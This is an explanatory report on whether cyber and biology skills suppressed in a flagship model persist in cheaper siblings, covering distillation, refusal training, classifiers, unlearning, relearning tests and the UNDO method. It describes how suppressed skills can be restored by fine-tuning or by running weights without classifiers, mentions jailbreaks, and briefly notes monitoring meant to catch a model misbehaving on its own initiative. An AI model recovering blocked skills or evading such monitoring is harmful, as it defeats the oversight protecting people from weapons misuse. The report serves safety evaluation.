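# Whether suppressed offensive skills persist in cheaper models of the same family

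## Model families, distillation and the ways a skill can be suppressed

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a huge body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Many developers sell their models as a family. The most capable model in a developer's current family is the flagship, and the others are its siblings, which are usually smaller, cheaper or more restricted.

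The strongest models can find weaknesses in software and spot what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. These abilities are useful to security staff and biologists, but they are offensive skills when someone uses them to attack a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers often say that a cheaper model in the same family has less of these skills than the strongest one, that they left the skills out of its training, or that they block them. The cheaper model is the one most people can afford to run in bulk, so it matters whether such claims are true, and whether the model has lost the skill or just doesn't show it.

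In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a typical model family, in three sizes: Sol, then the flagship; Terra, a mid-priced model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave the launch prices. Five weeks later, OpenAI cut two of them (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The table shows prices in US dollars per million tokens, first for the text a customer sends and then for the text the model writes.

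| Model | At launch, 26 June 2026 | From 30 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

After the July cut, one attempt at a task with Sol cost as much as about 25 attempts of the same length with Luna. The gap narrowed temporarily later in the year, when OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list showed Sol at a promotional $4 and $20. OpenAI set that offer to end on 30 November.

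Large models cost a lot to run, which is the main reason for selling small ones. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, explain that each query needs so much memory and computation that providers must serve the largest models from clusters of graphics processors, which is too slow and expensive for many high-volume uses. Many tasks also don't need the largest model. OpenAI gives the example of a coding job in which Sol settles the plan and Luna then writes the well-specified changes and runs the tests. Competition is another reason to sell small models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

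A claim about Sol's skills is hard to check without the generation number, because the name has changed tiers. In June, "Sol" referred to a flagship model. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna at half the old price or less, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, places both below a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

### Distillation

Developers can make the cheaper models in a family in more than one way, and the price doesn't indicate which they used. They can train a small model from scratch, without using the flagship, or they can use distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Some developers disclose that they use it. For example, *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on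 small models from the French company Mistral, names the larger Mistral models used as teachers.

Distillation has two main channels, and the older one is the teacher's output probabilities. Fang and colleagues use the example of a cat picture, which an ordinary training label would mark only as "cat". A teacher might instead assign 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, which shows that this cat looks much more like a fox than a rabbit. Training then reduces the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum over all options of q × ln(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for an option and p is the student's. If a student gave 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the same four animals, the divergence would be about 0.11; a perfect match would give zero. In a language model, the options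 are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the calculation repeats at every position in the text.

Developers rarely need to rely on the teacher alone. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) write the quantity that training minimises as (1 − α) × L₁ + α × L₂, where L₁ measures how badly the student predicts the real next token in its training text, L₂ measures its distance from the teacher, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In their experiments, pure distillation (α = 1) generally did worse than a mixture. A student trained on a mixture learns from both the teacher and its own training text, so a developer who removes virology from the teacher but leaves it in that text has not kept it from the student.

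The other channel is text written by the teacher. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if they were ordinary documents. *StatLLaMA* (2026) explains that matching probabilities requires the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, which customers of a closed model often cannot get, whereas training on text requires only the finished answers. A developer distilling its own flagship can use either channel. The text can also include the teacher's reasoning. Fang and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer trained much smaller students on its full solutions, including the intermediate steps.

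Distillation produces a partial copy of the teacher, and a stronger teacher does not always pass on more. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion weights under teachers of several sizes. Among the teachers with the most training, one the same size as the student raised its average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3% over ordinary training, while one nearly five times larger raised it by 2.8%. Mistral's developers also found that the smaller of two teachers gave better students in the first stage of training, though their models did benefit from a more capable teacher in the later stage. These results concern general ability, but they count against inferring a cheaper model's offensive skills directly from the flagship's.

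A distilled model can match its teacher's score and still behave differently. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that distillation preserves what the developer chose to train on and measure, and only loosely constrains the rest. Wang cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher, which accuracy scores had missed.

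### Four kinds of suppression

Suppression is any measure that stops a model from showing a skill, whether or not the skill is still in its weights. Developers suppress skills in four broad ways, which they often combine.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI, for example, trains GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited cyber assistance even when users disguise what they want. This training changes the weights, but it aims to change how the model responds to a type of request, not to erase the knowledge behind the answer. A student can inherit refusals if the distillation prompts include dangerous requests, because the teacher's refusals then become part of the student's training text. But Wang warns that a student can keep the teacher's style of refusing while losing its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), or can draw the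 line between harmful and harmless requests in a different place. If the prompts contain nothing dangerous, the student may never see a refusal, even as it picks up the teacher's general programming ability.

**Classifiers** are separate detectors that screen a model's traffic and block or redirect risky requests without changing the model's weights. OpenAI runs cyber and biology classifiers on GPT-5.6's output as the model generates it. In higher-risk cases, a detection can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and the customer never receives an answer that fails the review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the family, adds that Sol and Terra also run with classifiers that read activations, the model's internal signals as it computes. A student model cannot inherit a classifier, because the classifier is a separate program. At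 most, the student's training data will lack the blocked answers if the text was collected from behind a classifier. Text that a developer generates in-house with the classifier switched off does not have this gap.

When a classifier stops the flagship from answering a request, a sibling may take over as the fallback model. OpenAI, for example, lets ChatGPT users retry a stopped prompt on a lower-capability model. The sibling then receives the requests that looked too risky for the flagship, so its remaining skills matter more than its price suggests.

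**Withheld training** means leaving a skill's tasks or texts out of training so that the developer does not deliberately teach it. A company might drop papers on dangerous pathogens from the training text, or give a model no practice at attacking software. This shapes the weights from the start instead of altering them afterwards. A student trained only on the outputs of such a model should have the same gap, because its teacher never acquired the skill. The gap can still close, though. Attacking software draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a model that programs well may pick up some of the skill without being taught it. The student's own training text may also contain the missing documents. And if the developer filtered only the sibling's data, answers written by an unfiltered flagship can reintroduce the subject.

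**Unlearning** is further training that changes a model's weights and is meant to remove a chosen skill or body of knowledge. Unlike refusal training, it targets the knowledge itself. An unlearned teacher answers poorly on the chosen subject, so its outputs should pass little of that knowledge to a student. If the student starts with fresh weights and has no other source, it could end up with less of the knowledge than the teacher, whose weights may still hold traces. Experiments on suppressed teachers can test this prediction. The argument fails when a developer builds the student by trimming the teacher's weights, because the student may then inherit those traces.

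### Suppression and removal

Removing a skill is a stronger result than suppressing it, because a model that has lost a skill relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. For example, two models might both do no better than guessing on a quiz about sailors' knots. The first used to score 90%, until its developer trained it to stop answering correctly, while the second never saw a page about knots. Both then get the same extra training on a sailing manual. If the first is back at 85% after ten pages and the second needs two hundred to get there, the first model's weights still held the knowledge, and its developer had suppressed the skill without removing it. If both need about two hundred pages, removal is the better description.

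This procedure is a relearning test. It needs the comparison between the two models because the first might learn quickly only because knots are an easy subject. The original quiz could not distinguish the two models, since they had the same score before the extra training.

Of the four kinds of suppression, only unlearning is meant to remove a skill the model already has, and whether a given method succeeds has to be tested by experiment. A classifier cannot remove a skill because it does not change the weights, and refusal training is not designed to. Withholding training may leave no skill to remove, provided the model did not acquire it another way.

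### What cyber and biology tests measure

A typical cyber test gives a model some software or a simulated network and records how far it gets. Turning a flaw into an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it, is harder than finding the flaw, and carrying out a whole attack without human help is harder still. In OpenAI's tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of exploits but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. "Reduced cyber skills" could therefore refer to any of these abilities, and another model in the family that fails at the hardest tasks may still be useful for easier ones.

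Biology tests of this kind mostly measure knowledge and troubleshooting on paper. OpenAI uses 350 virology questions from the research group SecureBio, each describing a laboratory scenario and offering four to ten statements about it. A model earns credit only if it chooses every true statement and no false ones, and 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. Another test has 156 questions about errors in 52 laboratory protocols that are not available online, and is meant to measure the practical knowledge that scientists pick up at the bench. OpenAI reasons that lacking such knowledge is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known weapon, but this is a hypothesis. A model that passes can give good advice, but the tests don't measure how much a novice could do with it.

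Research on suppression often uses a simpler test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 questions, written by experts at a cost of more than $200,000. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) counts 3,668 in the released set. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the developers wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They designed the test to be used in evaluating unlearning methods. A good method should lower a model's WMDP score without changing its results on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam.

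WMDP takes little compute to run and is easy to compare across models, which explains much of its appeal. But it measures dangerous capability only indirectly, because its questions cover material near the hazard and are multiple-choice, a format no attacker would use. A high score does not show that a model can guide someone through making a weapon. If a model scores low, that might mean only that training has damaged its answers to multiple-choice questions, and that it can still give the same facts in open conversation.

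Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, and an earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% on it when refusals earned nothing and 83.8% when OpenAI treated them as questions the model could have answered correctly. The expert baseline is 80%, so whether the model beats the experts depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, extra training, longer runs or a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries) could bring out more capability.

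A low score for a cheaper model in the family can have any of four causes, and the evaluator has to work out which one applies. The skill may be absent from the weights. It may be hidden, meaning that it is in the weights but refusal training or incomplete unlearning keeps it out of the answers. A classifier may have blocked the answer before it reached the tester. Or the test may have been poor, with too few attempts or the wrong tools. These causes carry very different risks. A blocked skill becomes available again as soon as someone runs the model without its classifier, whereas a model that lacks the skill has to be taught it.

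## Establishing how the sibling was made and what was suppressed

Before running any tests, an evaluator can often tell whether a skill is blocked or absent by reading the developer's system cards, launch announcements, technical reports, and the pages where customers apply for wider access. The relevant statements are usually only a sentence or two long and are easy to overinterpret.

### Questions for the public record

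The evaluator needs to know how the sibling is related to the flagship. In the closest case, the developer sells the same weights as two products with different software around them. The sibling then has every skill the flagship has, and any gap between their test results comes from the safeguards in that software.

In other families, the two models share a starting point. A developer may train one model on a huge body of text and then train copies of it further in different ways. Both copies begin with whatever dangerous knowledge that text contained.

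A sibling may instead start from different weights and learn from the flagship's outputs, or the developer may train it in a separate run that doesn't use the flagship. Even a separate run can give the sibling the same skill independently, because the developer will probably use the same web text and programming exercises for both models.

These relations can overlap. DeepSeek made its small R1 models by training open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on R1's solutions, as names like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B indicate. The small models started with whatever computer security knowledge the Qwen and Llama models had, so someone tracing a skill in one of them has to examine both R1 and the original Qwen or Llama model.

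What the developer did about the skill matters as much as lineage, because it determines what to test. If the developer tried to reduce the skill in the weights, the test is how quickly a little training brings it back. If the developer never taught the skill, the test is how much of it the model picked up anyway. If the developer only blocked the skill, which includes training the model to refuse, the test is whether the block holds.

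Anthropic's flagship Claude tier, Mythos, is open only to vetted customers. Fable is on general sale, and Opus and Sonnet are cheaper siblings. The table compares Anthropic's statements about these four tiers with statements from other developers.

| Model | Developer's statement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Same weights as the matching Mythos model, with more safeguards | The skill is present and blocked | How well the block holds |
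| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic experimented with reducing its cyber skills | An attempt to change the weights | Whether the skill fell, and how fast it returns |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not optimized for cyber | No emphasis on cyber in training | How much skill came with general ability |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not specifically trained for cyber; some training data from unnamed models | No targeted cyber training | How much skill came with general ability; whether the flagship was a teacher |
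| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Cyber safeguards, which Anthropic adjusts for verified customers | The skill is present and blocked | How well the block holds; how Anthropic made the models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Three sizes, with trained refusals and classifiers | The weights are not identical; OpenAI blocks risky requests | Whether Terra and Luna learned from Sol |
| Small DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models | Distilled | The models learned from a teacher | Which dangerous subjects the teacher's outputs covered |

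### One set of weights under two names

The clearest statement on lineage concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 Anthropic released what was then its strongest model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small group of partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It priced both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

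Anthropic repeated the statement for both successors. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations "sharing identical model weights". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the November announcement of the current flagship, uses the phrase "the same underlying model". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the newest system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also gives the more permissive safeguards on Mythos as the only difference.

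If Fable is worse than Mythos at attacking software, then, the classifiers are the reason. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tests as Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, because the classifiers route such requests to Opus 4.8. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, though the score alone might suggest a model only as skilled as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic can also change what Fable does without further training. At launch, the classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. According to the news items on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the company later announced changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. Anthropic also changed its policy on cyber requests. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not allow at launch. Because the safeguards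 change, the date of a document matters. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the system card because it had already replaced one safeguard, a measure against helping others build frontier AI models.

The name "Mythos" is also ambiguous. In June, Anthropic planned to give partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, a model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Selected biologists would get one with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on. Two customers could therefore both say they had the unrestricted model but be blocked on different subjects.

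The 5.1 card uses the name "Mythos 5.1" for two versions of the model. The version that customers can apply for has looser safeguards in certain domains. The version in Anthropic's evaluations has no safeguards and "reflects the model's underlying capabilities". Only results from the version without safeguards are evidence of what the weights contain. Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 5 include the safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. An evaluator who compares a default Opus 5 score with a Mythos 5.1 score may therefore be comparing a model with safeguards to one without them.

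### Skills that Anthropic did not set out to teach

Anthropic tried to lower the skill itself in one of its cheaper models, Opus 4.7. It wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber skills, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. This is the only statement in the table about reducing a skill in the weights, and it describes an experiment without giving a result.

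An announcement that a sibling is weaker than the flagship is even less informative. When it released Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, the flagship at the time. That statement ranks the two models without explaining the ranking, and it would be equally true of a distilled model, a smaller model trained separately, or a model whose developer had worked to suppress its skills.

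In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which was released in July, Anthropic calls the model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes any cyber skill to general improvement. Anthropic also writes that Sonnet 5 is "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" and that any such skill probably comes from general ability.

These are fairly weak claims of withheld training. They concern what Anthropic was aiming at, and Anthropic doesn't say that it kept texts about hacking out of the training data, which included public web pages and so a great deal of writing about security. Anthropic describes filtering the data, with methods that include removing duplicates and "classification", but in the card's account of training it doesn't say which subjects, if any, it filtered out. "Optimized" is also a looser word than "trained", since a model can have had some practice at cyber tasks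 without its developer having optimized it for them. In both cases Anthropic writes that the skill "likely" comes from general ability, so it is inferring where the skill came from.

A model can perform very well on a task even if its developer did not explicitly train it for that task. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 includes an example from biology, in which a model must predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, yet Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built specifically for work on proteins.

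Evaluators also need to check which skills the claim covers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suggests that the model is weaker in both cyber offence and biological threats "in part by avoiding relevant training". Anthropic's sentence about Opus 5 covers only cyber tasks. Anthropic may well have avoided training it in dangerous biology too, but an evaluator who needs to rely on that should ask Anthropic rather than take it from a commentator.

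A claim about one model also does not carry over to the next. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company reported. The cyber paragraph in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 no longer mentions an absence of cyber training. It describes safeguards that enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5. Six days later, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 at the same price per token as Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says the model's cyber skills are on a par with those of Opus 5, and that this is why it is the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards like those on the company's most capable models. Anthropic did not think Sonnet 5's cyber skills needed such safeguards, but one generation later it blocks those of Sonnet 5.5. A customer who kept relying on the statement about Sonnet 5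 would have missed the change.

Access programmes also provide evidence, though developers don't write them with this question in mind. On its product page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on Mythos, and it offers verified teams "adjusted safeguards". If approval can unlock a skill, the skill must already be in the weights, unless the company serves verified customers a separately trained model. "Adjusted safeguards" would be a strange description of a separate model, so an evaluator can be fairly confident that the suppression in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 is a block, even without knowing how Anthropic made either model.

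### What the accounts of training leave out

Opus 5 may be a distilled version of Mythos 5, but the evidence is circumstantial. Opus 5 is cheaper, it came out about six weeks later, and Anthropic trained it partly on "synthetic data generated by other models". Distillation would also be a sensible way to build such a model.

But Anthropic does not name those other models in its account of how it trained Opus 5. It also uses the same phrase for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and for the 5.1 pair. If the phrase were enough to show that Opus 5 was distilled from the flagship, it would also show that the flagship was distilled from some stronger model that Anthropic hasn't mentioned. Synthetic data can include practice problems, rewritten documents and simulated conversations, and a model much weaker than the one in training can produce some of these. We therefore can't tell from the phrase how much of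 Opus 5's software skill, if any, came from Mythos 5.

Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the newest card, for Mythos 5.2, and earlier ones, so readers can't learn from these summaries how the models differ. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI on the June launch, lists the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

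Product names don't show how a model was made. Anthropic calls Opus 5 an "upgrade" to Opus 4.8, which could mean that it continued training the older model, or only that the new one replaces it in the catalogue. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls that model the first of a "Claude 5.5 family", and Sonnet 5.5 is the second. A family in this sense is a group of products, which may or may not have been trained from the same starting point.

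Anthropic mentions that it has a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5 without any safeguards, in addition to the model it released. For the 5.1 models, it says it gave outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic can therefore produce a model that is useful for the same work but lacks the trained restraint. Evaluators with access to a helpful-only version can measure skill with far less interference from refusals, so they may want to ask the developer whether one exists.

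### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, including Sol and Luna. Models of different sizes can't have identical weights, so Luna can't simply be Sol with stricter classifiers, unlike Fable, which is Mythos with stricter classifiers. OpenAI could still have trained Luna on Sol's answers, trimmed it from a larger model or trained it separately.

OpenAI has been more explicit about suppression. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it described training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, adding protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorized. Its most advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. These measures all block use of the skills rather than remove them, since OpenAI couldn't restrict access to skills the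 model no longer had. Astra's system card also describes monitoring of all outside use of the model with tools. That monitoring is meant to catch the model misbehaving on its own initiative, so an evaluator shouldn't count it as a measure against users who ask for help with an attack.

Several developers say that they distil. DeepSeek does so for the small R1 models, Alibaba for the smaller Qwen3 models, and Google for Gemma 3, a set of small models whose weights anyone can download. Mistral names its teachers. A named teacher gives the evaluator a second model to examine, and any skill it displays is one to look for in the student. This still doesn't establish what was suppressed, because a developer can disclose the teacher and the method without disclosing how many of the training prompts concerned malware or pathogens, or whether the teacher refused to answer them.

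Outsiders can also distil a model. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's outputs, and Fable 5 has a classifier meant to detect such attempts. The company worries that the resulting models could reach the public without appropriate safeguards. A flagship's skills can therefore appear in a cheap model outside its family, and that model's developer has good reason not to disclose which model it was distilled from.

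### Two common misreadings

The fact that Luna is smaller than Sol doesn't establish that it was distilled from Sol. An evaluator who assumes it was could plausibly conclude either that Luna must have inherited some of Sol's ability to find bugs, or that Luna must be fairly safe because Sol refuses dangerous requests and would have passed on refusals instead of skills. The accurate entry is "smaller, lineage not established", and the evaluator would need to test Luna itself to find out what it can do. It would also be a mistake to assume that a restricted sibling is always smaller, since Fable is the same size as Mythos.

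The other misreading is to take "reduced" to mean "removed". An evaluator might summarize the statement about Opus 4.7 as "Anthropic removed the model's cyber skills", but Anthropic described an experiment, which may have failed or worked only partly. Even a large drop in test scores wouldn't show whether the skill was gone or merely hidden, which takes a relearning test to find out. It is also a misreading to shorten "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" to "has no cyber skills".

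In the statements quoted here, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have removed a skill. Until a developer makes that claim and supports it with a relearning test, an evaluator should assume that a reduced skill may still be in the weights.

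## What a student inherits from a suppressed teacher

A developer could unlearn an offensive skill in its flagship model and then distil that model into a sibling, the student, hoping that the student won't inherit any remaining traces of the skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on small models and found that it works if the student starts from random weights.

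Several studies from 2026 seem to contradict this, because their students picked up traits that appeared nowhere in the training text. Part of the apparent conflict comes from confusing skills with tendencies. A skill is something a model can do, such as multiplication, while a tendency is something it is inclined to do, such as deleting a file when archiving it would be enough.

### Two students that behave alike

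Lee and colleagues used Korean as the unwanted skill because they could add it to a model or leave it out. They trained a model with 100 million weights, built on the design of Google's Gemma 2, on about a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. This bilingual model stands in for a flagship with a dangerous skill. They also trained a model of the same design, which they call an oracle, on the English text alone. The oracle shows what perfect removal would look like, since it never learned Korean.

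A parallel experiment in arithmetic used models with 300 million parameters. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The comparison model was trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems used to train the full model.

Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on English and Korean text, and the difference between them fell almost to zero. They trained a second model the same way, starting from random weights. Both students then gave nearly the same outputs as their teacher, so a tester who saw only their answers could not have told them apart.

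The relearning test did distinguish them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the students and the teacher on about 8 million tokens of Korean over 500 steps. Relearning speed depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, so they tried ten rates and, at each point in training, used the result from the rate that had restored the most Korean.

| Model | Starting weights | Earlier training | Learning Korean in the test |
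| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-only model | Random | English text | Slow |
| Fresh student | Random | Imitating the English-only model | About as slow |
| Bilingual student | Already trained on English and Korean | Imitating the English-only model | Much faster |

The arithmetic models showed the same pattern, and it held at every learning rate.

The students differed because many settings of the weights give the same predictions on a body of text, and training tends to settle on one near its starting point. The bilingual student already had Korean vocabulary and grammar in its weights. To imitate a model with no knowledge of Korean, it only had to stop them from affecting its predictions. After that its error was close to zero, so nothing in the training pushed it to erase the Korean from its weights.

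A toy model with two weights, a and b, answers a question with a × b. The right answer is 5, and training has left the model with a = 5 and b = 1. A developer then trains it to answer 0. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so b at first moves five times as fast as a. If the steps are small, training ends with b at 0 and a still at about 4.9. A fresh model with a = 0.1 and b = 0 also answers 0. But if someone trains both models to answer 5, the first step moves b about 49 times as far in the suppressed model, because b's effect on the answer is proportional to a.

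Real models have far more weights, and Lee and colleagues measured how fast skills returned but did not locate the leftover knowledge. Still, the comparison with the fresh student makes other explanations hard to support. Both students learned from the same teacher on the same text, Korean was equally hard for both, and they differed only in their starting weights.

### Distilling an unlearned teacher

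A developer with a bilingual flagship has no English-only model to copy, and if it had one, it could sell that model instead. It has only the flagship and some method of unlearning, so Lee and colleagues replaced the perfect teacher with models they had suppressed using three published methods. Each method minimises the sum of two quantities, one chosen to damage the unwanted skill and the other to protect everything else.

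- Gradient Difference minimises −L_forget + L_retain. Both terms measure how badly the model predicts text, on Korean and on English respectively. The minus sign means that training makes the Korean predictions worse.
- Maximizing Entropy minimises L_uniform + L_retain. The term L_uniform is smallest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability on Korean text, so training pushes it towards blind guessing.
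- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) minimises L_misdirect + L_preserve. It works on the model's activations instead of its predictions. Training pushes the activations for Korean text in a random direction and holds those for English text near their original values.

Before the relearning test, these methods seem to work very well. After 100 steps of Maximizing Entropy, the bilingual model's prediction error rose from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean, but only from 4.94 to 4.99 on English. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would score about 12.45, so the suppressed model did hardly better than chance on Korean. The methods also need very few labels, as Lee and colleagues had to mark less than 0.01% of the training text as wanted or unwanted. But the suppressed models relearned Korean quickly, as unlearned models generally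 do.

Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh model of the same size and design, training it to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers had, in some cases nearly as slowly as the model that had never seen the unwanted data.

How well a student turned out depended on its teacher. RMU did worst in arithmetic. Its teacher got 62% of problems right in addition and subtraction, the skills to be kept, and 6.8% in multiplication and division, the skills to be removed. The Maximizing Entropy teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but less well than the other students. An evaluator told that a developer unlearned a skill before distilling should therefore ask for the teacher's scores on both the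 wanted and the unwanted subject.

The fresh students were distilled on the original text mix, half of it Korean, so they read as much Korean as the bilingual model had. They learned little from it because they were trained to reproduce the suppressed teacher's near-random guess at each next word, rather than to predict the word that actually came next, as an ordinary model is.

### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

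Training a fresh student costs about as much as training the original model, since Lee and colleagues gave the distilled models the same number of training steps as the models they replaced. They therefore tried a cheaper variant, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them. A copy of the suppressed model becomes the student, after its weights have changed according to the formula

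θ_perturbed = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

Here θ_suppressed stands for the weights of the unlearned model and N for random initial weights, like those of a new model. α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the old weights shrink, and β scales the noise. This α is unrelated to the one that balances a teacher against real text in ordinary distillation. When α is 0 the model is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it becomes a new random model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.40 and a noise value of 0.05 give 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.163. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the old weight, which fits the finding that α affected robustness much more than β did.

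The damaged copy then trains on the outputs of the undamaged suppressed model. Lee and colleagues stopped training when the copy had recovered 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skill, or after one pass through the original training data.

More damage slowed relearning, but repair then took more compute. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance to relearning improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55 upwards. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and requiring labels for 0.01% of the training data. In the same tests, SAM and RepNoise, two earlier methods designed to resist relearning, lost much of their effect by 500 steps.

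A developer who only wants to clean up an existing flagship would still pay 60–80% of the cost of training it again, which is a huge sum. The economics are better for a developer who was going to distil a small sibling into fresh weights anyway, because they have accepted most of the cost and unlearning in the teacher first adds little.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Korean and multiplication are stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on the biology and cyber questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. They used Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion weights. They first made the model unlearn the knowledge with RMU or Maximizing Entropy, then applied UNDO, and then tried to restore the knowledge in seven ways.

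UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects and with both unlearning methods. The UNDO models also lost some general knowledge, scoring 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, the broad exam. Other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general knowledge about as well, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it had shown with Korean and arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the damaged models too little. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, but Lee's team had the compute to repair it on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that. In the small models, repairing the damage from α = 0.6 had taken about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The Gemma results fit this explanation. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After repair, it scored 49% with α at 0.25, 37% at 0.35, and 25% at 0.6, the score expected from guessing on a four-option exam.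 The team expects a developer with its own training data and far more compute to do better, which is plausible, but they could not test it.

The settings Lee and colleagues had to use also limit what the test can show about distillation. With α at 0.25 and β at 0, UNDO added no noise and multiplied every weight by 0.75, so the student started with the suppressed teacher's weights, all scaled down by the same factor. They never distilled a WMDP-suppressed model into a fresh one. Their evidence that a fresh student does not inherit a suppressed skill comes entirely from Korean and arithmetic in very small models, and applying it to virology or hacking is an extrapolation.

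### How far this reaches a commercial sibling

A commercial sibling could differ from the fresh students in several ways, most of which would make it more likely to keep the skill.

The student's starting weights matter most. DeepSeek's small R1 models began as existing Qwen and Llama models, so their closest match in the experiments is the bilingual student, which retained its Korean ability while being trained to imitate a teacher without it. Similarly, if a sibling model shares the flagship's starting weights and the developer applies unlearning only to the flagship, the sibling may well retain its original underlying knowledge when trained to imitate the flagship.

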